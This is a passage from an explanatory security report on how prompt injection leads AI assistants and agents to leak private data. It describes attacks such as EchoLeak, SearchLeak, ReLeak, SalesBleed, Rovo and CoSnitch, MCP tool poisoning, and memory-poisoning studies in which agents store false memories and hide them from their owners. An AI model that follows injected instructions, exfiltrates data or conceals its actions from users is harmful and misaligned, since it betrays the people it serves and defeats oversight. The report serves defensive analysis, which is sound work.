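An answer is new text, so it starts without a label. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's chat shows the highest-priority label among the items it used, and a new document made from labelled items inherits that label and its protection settings. If Copilot can't apply the label, perhaps because the destination is read-only, it does not add the text, according to another Microsoft guidance page. This check at a trust boundary works because software outside the model can record which items went into the context window, and it doesn't have to work out which of them influenced the answer.

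The remedy has gaps, however. Microsoft's page on secure collaboration lists support for inheritance only in Copilot for Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. According to Microsoft's page on its Purview compliance tools, new items inherit no protection from files that are encrypted but unlabelled. Coverage is growing. In July 2026, the community site Collab365 Spaces advised readers in *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* to generate a harmless test file and check whether the label carried through. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* also says that organisations must validate inheritance when agents produce the output.

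A single label also can't always express the right restriction. Suppose a manager who belongs to both the personnel and legal departments asks for a summary of two files, one restricted to each department. Only people in both departments should be able to open the summary. Under the highest-priority rule, it takes one of the two labels, so everyone in that department can read material restricted to the other. Labels also apply to whole files or messages, so text copied from a chat answer into a forum post loses its label.

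Labels can also keep text out of the context window. A company can set a data loss prevention policy that excludes any email or document with a given label from Copilot's processing. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a policy with a labelled email about a fictitious project. Copilot returned a message that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

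In early 2026 the rule failed for two mail folders. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using email labelled confidential, and Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a "code issue" affecting Sent Items and Drafts. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder should have been easy. Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It also told the BBC, as GMX reported, that Copilot was designed to exclude protected content and had not behaved as intended.

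The labels were intact, and the fault was an ordinary bug in the code that should have enforced them. Such a bug is easier to fix than a problem inside the model, but it shows that a policy covering all email protects only the folders where the check runs.

### Permission to read and permission to direct

Microsoft's defence applies to one kind of retrieval failure, in which a user sees material she was allowed to open but would not otherwise have found. For example, an employee asks about pay policy, and the assistant quotes a colleague's salary review from a folder shared by mistake. Without the assistant, she would have had to know the folder existed or go looking for it. That obscurity limited the damage from careless sharing, although nobody designed it as a safeguard.

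No attacker is involved and the access check worked as configured, so the remedy is mostly to tidy up permissions and files. Microsoft's guide for administrators states that Copilot can respond with any data the user has permission to access, and recommends tools that find overshared sites and clear out old files. An administrator can also hide a whole SharePoint site from Copilot while leaving it open to its members. Data-protection law raises the separate question of whether the assistant should have processed the salary review at all.

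In the other kind of failure, an outsider's text is retrieved alongside private material and controls what the system does with it. A permission filter can't prevent this, even if its data is current, because the employee is entitled to read both the stranger's email in her mailbox and the contract retrieved with it. The filter checks who may read each passage, but not whether the author of one passage should have any say over how the others are used.

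Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted input makes a language model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that an email from outside an organisation should not be able to relate to data from inside it, and that allowing this violates least privilege.

The rule is hard to follow in practice. A harness that can identify an email's sender could keep outside email and internal documents out of the same context window. But an employee who wants to answer a customer's email using the company's price list needs both, and companies buy assistants in large part to handle requests like this.

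### Three leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have repeatedly built working exfiltration attacks on this second failure, or something close to it. The table compares three disclosures by how data got in and out. The scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

| Attack | Way in | What the user does | Way out | CVSS score | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
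| EchoLeak | Email from outside | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Image in the answer, relayed by Teams | 9.3 or 7.5 | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Clicks the link | Image in the answer, relayed by Bing | 6.5 | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak (images) | Email from outside | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Image in the answer, relayed by Bing | Unconfirmed | 15 November 2026 |
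| ReLeak (files) | Email from outside | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Link in a generated file, fetched by Microsoft's servers | Unconfirmed | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak (code) | Email from outside | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Network connection from Copilot's code sandbox | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |

Ravia's team at Aim Labs found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). "Zero-click" means that the victim only has to use the product normally. The attacker's email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about a matching topic. Retrieval then copies the email into the context window, and the model follows the email's instructions to put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image automatically,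 so the data leaves as soon as the answer appears. The attack could expose anything in the context window, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's files and messages.

Four protections failed. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email, understandably, since ordinary office email is full of instructions to its recipients. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but did not recognise every way of writing a link. A content security policy, the list of sites from which a page may load images, blocked the attacker's server but permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and that service passed the data on. Finally, the email could stop Copilot from citing it as a source, and that citation would have given the employee a clue.

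Splitting documents into passages also helped the attackers. A short email has one vector and matches few questions, but the indexing program splits a long one into many passages, each of which can match a different topic. Ravia also found that small spelling changes, which should not stop a language model from understanding a text, could reduce the cosine similarity between the text and its altered copy to 0.7 in one OpenAI embedding model. That was lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. A filter that uses vectors to find copies of a known attack could therefore miss copies with altered spelling.

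Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack that delivers its instructions through a link instead. The address of Copilot's enterprise search page can include a search query, and Copilot treated that text as instructions. When the victim clicked a link to the genuine Microsoft site, Copilot searched her mailbox, calendar and files as if she had asked it to. The attacker could reach anything that she could open and Copilot could search. In the demonstration, the researchers took the title of an email, which can contain a one-time security code.

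All the documents that SearchLeak retrieved could have belonged to the victim. Checking the origin of each passage would not have caught the attack, because the attacker's text came in as the question. Pasted text creates a similar weakness in Opus 5.5, where the user's role tag covers words the user did not write.

Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any image code in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing's image search servers then fetched the attacker's URL.

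On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, announced three more zero-click attack chains. Simonovich (2026) presents them in *ReLeak* as a follow-up one year later. The attacks again began with an unopened email, and Copilot could reach private information that the user had permission to access. Faisal (2026) writes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to block any of the three.

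The image chain again used Bing as a relay, but without a click. In the file chain, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in it, and Microsoft's background processing of the file then sent the data out. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that the data was sent one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

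The code chain did not need a relay. Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, has no incoming or outgoing network traffic. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The sandbox is a conventional boundary that does not depend on how a language model treats its input, and engineers can in principle restore it completely.

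### What the severity scores measure

The scores do not rank the attacks by the harm they could do. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record for EchoLeak, lists a score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Only Microsoft counted a small effect on data integrity. The two assessments also differ on "scope", the setting that records whether a flaw affects resources beyond the authority of the flawed component. Microsoft decided that it did, which is close to saying that the attack crossed a trust boundary.

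SearchLeak scored only 6.5 on CVSS, although Microsoft rated it critical on its own separate scale. The required click, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives as the reason for the lower score, explains only part of the gap from EchoLeak's 9.3. Adding a click to the database's CVSS settings for EchoLeak lowers its score from 7.5 to 6.5, so the rest of the gap comes from judgements about scope and integrity. Against a given employee, the two attacks reach much the same data.

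### Closed exits

Microsoft has not described its fixes in detail, so the evidence about them comes mainly from what researchers could still do afterwards. That evidence suggests that the company blocked particular routes for sending data out. An outside email could still direct Copilot more than a year after EchoLeak became public. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sites in 2025 and served as the relay for SearchLeak. It could still relay data after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, when the Cato team made its reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026.

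SearchLeak began with a kind of link that Varonis had reported in the consumer version of Copilot in August 2025 and that Microsoft had patched there in January 2026, as The Next Web recounts. This kind of link still worked in the enterprise product. In August 2026, Varonis disclosed another chain, CoSnitch, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes as combining malicious links with Copilot's persistent memory.

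Another way to leak data from Copilot appeared and was fixed between EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* shows how a shared Word document could make Copilot find an email and send its contents out through a request for a web font. A new preview feature displayed the page that requested the font. The policy for fonts was looser than the one for images, and the policies also differed between Microsoft applications. The researcher reported the flaw on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 5 March 2026.

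That fault was therefore open during the weeks when Copilot was processing email labelled confidential. No report suggests that anyone combined the two faults, but the overlap weakens Microsoft's assurance about that episode. Showing a user her own confidential email discloses nothing new to her, but once the email is in a context window that a stranger's text can influence, it might also reach people who have no right to read it.

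Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reuse of Bing supports it. However, Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and could repair all these flaws without customers installing anything. And as Embrace The Red argues, enforcement in such a system is realistic only at the outgoing channel, because nobody has a dependable fix for the injection itself.

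On that view, Microsoft was right to work on the exits, but handling them one by one was a weakness. Each new feature that displays a page, saves a file or runs a program can add an exit that earlier repairs did not cover. A broader rule would block all outgoing requests except those to addresses already known to be public. Embrace The Red reports that Google and OpenAI use their search indexes this way, so their assistants open only public web addresses on their own, and that Copilot still appeared to lack a similar protection in spring 2026. The index would not contain an address that an attacker has just filled with private data, but small amounts can still leak, for instance through the choice of which public pages to request.

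### Evidence of real attacks

There is no public evidence that anyone has used EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak outside research. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers, and The Next Web reports that the company found no malicious use of SearchLeak. Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published. Two STAR Labs catalogue entries, *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), list further Copilot disclosure flaws, scored 9.3 and 7.1, as not exploited.

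These statements offer limited reassurance. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation for EchoLeak, but it made that assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure. Customers would also have struggled to notice an attack. In all the chains in the table, Microsoft's infrastructure sent the final request to the attacker, so a company watching its own network would have seen, at most, an employee's browser contacting Teams or Bing. Microsoft is best able to search for past misuse, and the public has to rely largely on its account.

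## Tools and connectors: how separate functions combine into an attack path

The leaks from Copilot mostly went out through features not built for sending messages, such as image loading. An attacker may not need such a workaround when an assistant has tools meant for sending email and posting on forums. Each tool can pass a security review on its own and still supply one step of an attack that combines several.

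### One tool call from start to finish

Developers commonly attach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the major model providers have since adopted it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, often for one outside system such as a mailbox or a database, so it acts as a connector. The harness contains a client for each server. Because the format is shared, a developer can write a server once and publish it for many platforms.

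*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) divides a tool call into seven steps. Suppose the support employee asks the office assistant which product version a customer uses.

1. The client connects to the records server and asks for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. One tool might be `find_customer`, with the customer's name as its only argument.
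2. The harness puts this information into the context window with the employee's request.
3. The model chooses the tool and fills in the name.
4. The client sends the tool call to the server.
5. The server runs the query, using the credentials stored for the database.
6. The result goes back into the context window, where the model may use it to make another tool call.
7. The harness displays the answer.

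A tool's credentials don't have to enter the context window. Keeping them out protects the password, but anyone who can influence the tool call can still influence what the credentials are used for.

Attackers' text can enter at several of these steps. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes both tool descriptions and tool results among the entry points.

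| Text | When it enters the context window | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Before the first tool call | The server's developer, or someone who has taken over the server |
| User's request | At the start of the task | The user, and the authors of anything she pastes |
| Tool result | After each call | Anyone who can put text into the outside system |
| Error message | After a failed call | The server's developer, and sometimes the outside system |

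Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description. The description is in the context window from the start, so it can affect the model even if the model never calls the tool. Error messages can also carry instructions to the model, which is easy to overlook. The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), recommends passing error messages to the model so that it can correct its request and try again.

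The specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, rate-limit calls and sanitise outputs. It recommends that clients let a person refuse any tool call, and that they show the arguments first so the person can check whether private data is about to be sent out. Schema validation can reject a number where a name belongs, but like the login check on the records database, it can't establish whose text led to the request.

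### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can read private data, it processes text that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out. Each condition is an ordinary feature of a useful assistant. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources until all three are present.

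Sometimes a single server provides all the functions an attack needs. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which could read both private code repositories and problem reports that anyone may file, and could also publish proposed code changes. In other cases, the functions come from separate tools. A Model Context Protocol blog post on tool annotations (2026) describes a demonstration in which an attacker's calendar event reached an agent through a calendar server, and a separate tool completed the attack by running code on the user's computer. *MCP-38 (2026)*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that every tool in such a chain may comply fully with security policy.

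Whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. The protocol's maintainers write that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". A security team that reviews servers one at a time will miss the risk that comes from combining tools.

MCP lets a server describe its tools with annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data or that it interacts with the outside world. A client could use these to detect a dangerous combination of tools in a session. But a server can lie about its tools, so the specification directs clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. During the original review, one of MCP's creators asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The maintainers answer that annotations can help a client decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but guarantees have to come from controls such as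 network restrictions and sandboxes.

Willison is also suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. Microsoft could block the routes by which data could leave its own product, but no vendor can do that for combinations of tools that users put together themselves, so Willison advises those users to avoid having all three conditions at once. This advice covers only data theft, since an injection that makes an assistant delete files or post false answers needs neither private data nor a way to send it out.

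### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's conditions and turns them into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

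An agent that needs all three properties and can't start again with a fresh context window should work under supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Property [C] is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers changes of state, such as deleting a file or making a payment.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user with a spam message. The designer can restrict the assistant to mail from trusted senders, which removes [A]. She can run it in a test environment with no private data, which removes [B]. Or she can limit [C] by letting the assistant send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

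An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the web text stays in the context window.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in its answers, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also says the rule is a poor fit for some valuable uses, such as background tasks that nobody is watching.

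It can also be hard to tell whether a property is present. An email from a trusted colleague can still introduce [A], because the colleague may have forwarded a stranger's message. The rule gives reliable protection only if the designer can sort inputs by who wrote them, and the sender's address doesn't always identify the author.

### Counting paths through the office assistant

Each of the office assistant's connectors can be assigned to Willison's three groups.

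| Connector | Private data | Outsiders' text | Outward action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes | Yes | Sends mail |
| Shared files | Yes | No | None |
| Customer records | Yes | No | None |
| Public support forum | No | Yes | Posts replies |
| Web | No | Yes | Requests pages |

An attack path combines one source of outsiders' text, one private source and one outward action. In the forum example, the stranger's post led the assistant to take a customer's record from the customer database and publish it on the same forum. The number of paths is the product of the number of items in each group, which here is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

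Now the company adds a chat connector. It belongs to all three groups because chat holds private conversations, customers can write in some channels, and the assistant can post there.

| Configuration | *p* | *u* | *o* | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Chat added | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Original assistant with one outward action | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| One outward action, then chat added | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
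| Original assistant without the mailbox | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Original assistant with no outward action | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the sixth connector more than doubles the number of attack paths. Removing two outward actions eliminates two-thirds of them, but then adding chat brings the total to 32, which is more than at the start. The count reaches zero only when one group is empty, which is equivalent to Willison's rule.

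The office assistant has all three of Meta's properties, so under the Rule of Two it should not run unsupervised. If the employee had to approve every outward action, none of the 27 paths could finish without her. Approval is reasonable for mail and forum replies but much less practical for page requests, since she would have to inspect web addresses for hidden data many times a day. Meta suggests a different restriction for its example of a travel assistant, letting it open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed.

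### What the count ignores

A path count weights every path equally, so a route from the customer database to a public forum counts the same as one from a folder of lunch menus to a single recipient. It also records each path as either open or closed, although an injection may work only once in several hundred attempts. It leaves out longer routes, such as one where the assistant saves a stranger's text in a shared file and processes it again later.

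The paths also aren't independent, because they all pass through one context window. An attacker needs only one of them, so reducing 27 paths to nine does not reduce the risk by two-thirds. If the company keeps outgoing mail and removes the other two actions, the change does not affect an attacker who planned to use mail.

Established measures of attack surface avoid some of these faults, but they miss the effect of combinations because they add up individual items, while the number of attack paths multiplies as functions are combined. Michael Howard's Relative Attack Surface Quotient, proposed in 2003, counts features that attackers have often used, such as open network ports and services that run by default, weights each by its risk, and adds up the weights. *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), by Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, makes the idea more formal. It covers the methods, channels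 and stored data through which an attacker can put data into a system or get it out. It weights each by the damage it could do divided by the effort of reaching it, and estimates this ratio from the privileges involved and the access rights an attacker would need. It then adds the weights into separate totals for methods, channels and stored data.

When the company adds chat, the number of entries across the three groups in the first table rises from nine to twelve. An unweighted sum grows by a third, while the number of paths grows by 137%. Chat also adds the same amount to a sum whether or not the assistant can read private data. The older measures are better suited to conventional software, where developers have fixed in advance which input can reach which output.

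A company can combine the two approaches by giving each item a weight and multiplying the group totals. If mail required approval and the company judged that this made it a tenth as dangerous, *o* would fall from 3 to 2.1 and the score from 27 to 18.9. But the tenth is a guess, so the score would be no more reliable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead propose measures calculated from records of an agent's behaviour, including an "Unsafe Action Rate". These can measure how often attacks work, but only attacks that someone has tried. A path count is most useful earlier, when a company is deciding whether to connect something.

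### SalesBleed: from a public form to customer records

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses in the platform that the security company Zenity published on 24 September 2026.

The attack began at a Web-to-Lead form, a standard feature that lets visitors to a public website submit their details as potential customers. The form saved the attacker's text in the company's customer records. When an agent later read the text during normal work, it followed the instructions there and queried other records. The demonstration collected company names and deal sizes, but the same tool could reach accounts, contacts and more. The agent then put the data into output that caused a DNS lookup. A DNS lookup finds a website's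 numerical address by sending the website's name to outside servers, so any data placed in the name is sent to them too.

The attacker needed no Salesforce login and no click from an employee. Salesforce removed untrusted web addresses from an agent's output, but the DNS method bypassed this control. Zenity reported the weaknesses in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an earlier attack through the same kind of form, with a CVSS score of 9.4. According to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had issued patches by September 2025 that stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. In April 2026, a third set of findings concerned public forms connected to Agentforce and Microsoft's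 Copilot Studio. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, credits the discovery to Capsule Security and notes that both companies issued patches.

As with Copilot, blocking one route for data to leave did not stop outsiders' text from reaching the agents, and a company that invites enquiries can hardly stop its agents from reading them. The form also stored the stranger's text in the company's own database before any agent saw it, so a rule that treated internal records as trusted and web content as untrusted would have let it through.

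### Rovo: a tool that stayed on

Rovo, an agent from the software company Atlassian, works across products including Jira, which tracks tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, which stores documents. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed how an attacker could extract both tickets and documents.

In the demonstration, a user uploaded a guide found online, which contained hidden instructions, and asked Rovo to organise the team's tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as the task required, then added what it found to a web address belonging to the attacker. When its tool for opening pages requested that address, the attacker's website recorded the data. Rovo never asked for approval. If the user reopened the chat afterwards, they saw suggested ticket updates but no sign of the leak.

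The instructions could also have come from support tickets, web pages or outside connectors. PromptArmor identified a second way for data to leave, because Rovo displayed images from web addresses in its answers.

The attack worked even when an organisation had turned off web search for Rovo, because the setting removed the search but left the tool for opening search results. An administrator counting paths would have removed the web from both the sources of outsiders' text and the outward actions, but the second removal would have been a mistake, since Rovo could still request web pages. The count needs to be based on the tools the assistant can use, not on the labels in a settings menu. The administrator could have found the mistake by testing whether Rovo could still request a page from a server she controlled.

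Rovo could also open addresses it had constructed itself, which Meta had recommended restricting ten months earlier. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian acknowledged the report but sent nothing further in more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

### What surveys of tool servers have found

Anybody can publish an MCP server, so a company that connects to one depends on code from developers it may know nothing about. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes attaching tools through MCP a supply-chain problem. Several research teams have tried to measure how much MCP server code is unsafe.

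Kraishan's census is the largest of the scans with a measured error rate. He collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and was able to obtain and scan the code of 14,353. He also cites a 2025 study of open-source servers by Hasan and colleagues. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined servers from several public registries. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers on the internet in July 2026. Zhao and colleagues instead studied how many servers offer a tool that could serve as a step in an attack path.

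| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities |
| Li and Gao | Four registries | 833 vulnerable servers, at rates from 1.2% to 4.44% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools | 27.2% of servers and 8.7% of tools usable in an attack path |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers | 11.1% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% after correction |
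| Padilla | 414 live servers | 68 reportable vulnerabilities; 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access |

The percentages measure different things. Li and Gao's rates divide the number of vulnerable servers by what the paper describes as the number of extracted tools. If that description is accurate, the share of servers that are vulnerable is higher than the reported rates. Padilla's count of 68 vulnerabilities can't be converted to a share of servers, because one server can have several.

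Kraishan shows how much the choice of detector matters. He checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand and found that only 56% were real. For command injection, where input can make a server run an attacker's commands, only 17% were real. Correcting for this lowered the estimated share of servers with that flaw from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrections are uncertain because one person did all the checking, but surveys that report raw scanner results may be further off.

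After correction, most of the remaining problem was missing or inadequate authentication, which left about 6.8% of servers open to the network, often because of careless default settings. Kraishan found no tool poisoning, although his scanner would miss disguised instructions. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata. On this evidence, poisoned descriptions are rare in public registries, and tool results deserve more of a defender's attention than descriptions do. SalesBleed and Rovo both began with content that an agent read during a normal task.

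Two smaller studies start from known flaws, so they show what goes wrong but not how often. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities (2026)* filtered 119 public vulnerability records down to 24 that concerned MCP. Most were critical or high-severity, and command injection was among the main types. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions (2026)* collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

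Almost all of this work looks for defects in individual servers. If a company repaired every defect, its office assistant would still have 27 attack paths, because each path combines tools that work as their developers intended. Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring that risk. They used a language model and human reviewers to identify 5,666 tools that looked usable in an attack, then ran them and confirmed 1,062. Of these, 487 could bring in outsiders' text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out.

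Only two tools could do all three, and 1,043 of the 1,062, or 98%, could do just one. A reviewer looking for a tool that can steal data by itself would therefore approve nearly all of them. Choosing one tool from each group gives about 37.6 million combinations. Nobody could test them all, but a company only has to consider combinations of the tools it has installed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends testing those tools in combination as well as alone.

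Such a review can go out of date quickly. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host, and the protocol did not notify existing users. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish them from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool that used to read files becomes able to share them.

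OpenAI advises companies to block newly exposed actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. Without that step, an update that let the shared-files server create public links would give the office assistant a fourth outward action. The number of paths would rise from 27 to 36, even though nobody had installed a new connector.

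## Memory, caches and hand-offs between agents

Assistants increasingly carry text from one session to the next, so an attack can start in one session and end in another. If the harness opens a new chat by adding notes it saved last week, a stranger's words may be in the context window before the employee types anything. The count of attack paths covered only attacks that start and end in one session. Meta's Rule of Two has the same limit because it treats a fresh context window as a clean start.

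### Where text stays after a task

Saved memories are short notes about the user or her work that the harness adds to later conversations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent writes to its long-term memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to save something, or a standing rule in its system text to keep whatever seems important. It may condense a conversation that has become too long. It may also turn a finished task into a "skill", a written procedure for similar tasks. In all but the first case, the model decides what is worth keeping.

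When a long task nearly fills the context window, the harness has the model write a conversation summary, clears the window and continues from the summary. Scheduled tasks are saved instructions that the agent runs at set times, such as checking the inbox every hour. A prompt cache stores the results of calculations on text that a model has already processed, so the server does not have to repeat them. Logs record prompts, tool calls and answers for engineers and investigators.

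| Store | Who writes it | Who or what uses it later | Does its provenance survive? | Do the original permissions survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | The model, or a separate memory program | The model, in the user's later sessions | Usually not | No |
| Conversation summary | The model | The model, for the rest of the task | Usually not | No |
| Scheduled task | The user, or the model on her behalf | The model, often with nobody watching | Only the fact that someone saved it | No, each run uses the permissions the agent has at the time |
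| Prompt cache | The provider's servers | The same servers, for any request that matches | Only if the provider ties entries to customers | Only if the provider ties entries to customers |
| Log | The harness | Engineers, investigators, monitoring software | Yes, if the log keeps each message's role and connector | No, the log has its own access list |

The missing permissions can expose data even when nobody attacks. An employee who loses access to a project folder can still get answers from a saved memory that summarises a file in that folder, because the memory store is not linked to the folder's access control list.

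Logging improves record-keeping but can bring old text back into use. When an engineer asks an AI agent to find a fault in last month's logs, the agent may load strangers' messages from that month into a new context window, where it acts with the engineer's permissions.

### How a web page becomes a preference

Suppose the support employee asks the office assistant to summarise a page comparing backup services, on which one vendor has hidden text meant for AI assistants. The page arrives under the tool role, but while summarising it the model also saves a note that the employee prefers this vendor. A week later she asks for a shortlist of suppliers. The harness adds the note to the new context window with other facts about her, and the model puts the vendor first.

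The text gains authority at each stage. On the first day, the harness recorded that a connector had fetched it from a particular web address. The memory store holds it as something the assistant wrote. In the new session, it is part of the user's profile, which some harnesses place in the system text, the highest rank in the instruction hierarchy. Nobody has forged a role tag, and a model that gives weight to a user's stated preferences is behaving as its developers trained it to.

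Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) documents this route in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, it returned a normal-looking summary but also wrote the attacker's text into the user's permanent Copilot memory. In one example, the researchers made Copilot treat a known software vulnerability as harmless.

Copilot's memories had no expiry date, so the planted text stayed until the user found it in the memory settings and deleted it. Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove it. Those are the usual steps for shutting out an intruder, but they work by revoking access, which this attacker had never needed. Varonis adds that the write left no log entry that security software would flag.

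The memory flaw was one of three in CoSnitch. The others were a link that ran a prompt as soon as someone clicked it, and a way to send data out through Copilot's ability to open web pages. TechRadar gives the chain a severity score of 8.8. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited it. Such a patch stops new writes but does not by itself remove text that an attacker saved earlier.

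Copilot had been vulnerable to this before. The attack chain that Embrace The Red presented at DEF CON also took over its long-term memory, and combined that with data exfiltration to create a persistent backdoor.

Outside research, the motive for planting memories so far seems to be marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had seen many real attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memories. The attempts used links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, so the text arrived as the user's own request, as it did in SearchLeak. The report shows that people are trying this, but it does not count how many attempts succeeded.

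### One email and a scheduled check

Poisoned memory was also among four attacks on AI agents that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, tests how much an attacker can achieve with a single email against personal agents, which run for weeks, keep a memory and check their owner's mail.

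The researchers built 108 test cases, each with a false memory to plant and a later question that would show whether the attack had worked. They trained a model to write the malicious emails on 52 of the cases and tested it on the other 56. A real mail server delivered each email among harmless ones. The attacker had one attempt and never saw the agent's response. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave its owner no hint of it, and behaved differently in a later session.

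87.5% of the attacks met all these conditions against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. The rate was 71.4% for an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five kinds of hand-written attack never succeeded against either model, so both would have received a perfect score on a test that used only those. Newer models resist ordinary injections better, and these rates may not apply to them.

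Both figures come from scheduled inbox checks, which the agent runs without contacting the owner unless it finds something she asked to hear about. When the owner asked for the check herself, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%, partly because agents tend to tell a waiting user what they have done. MiniMax-M2.5, which gave unusually wordy replies, stored 98.2% of the false memories in this setting but hid only 21.4% of the attempts. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers who train agents to work quietly also make these attacks harder to notice.

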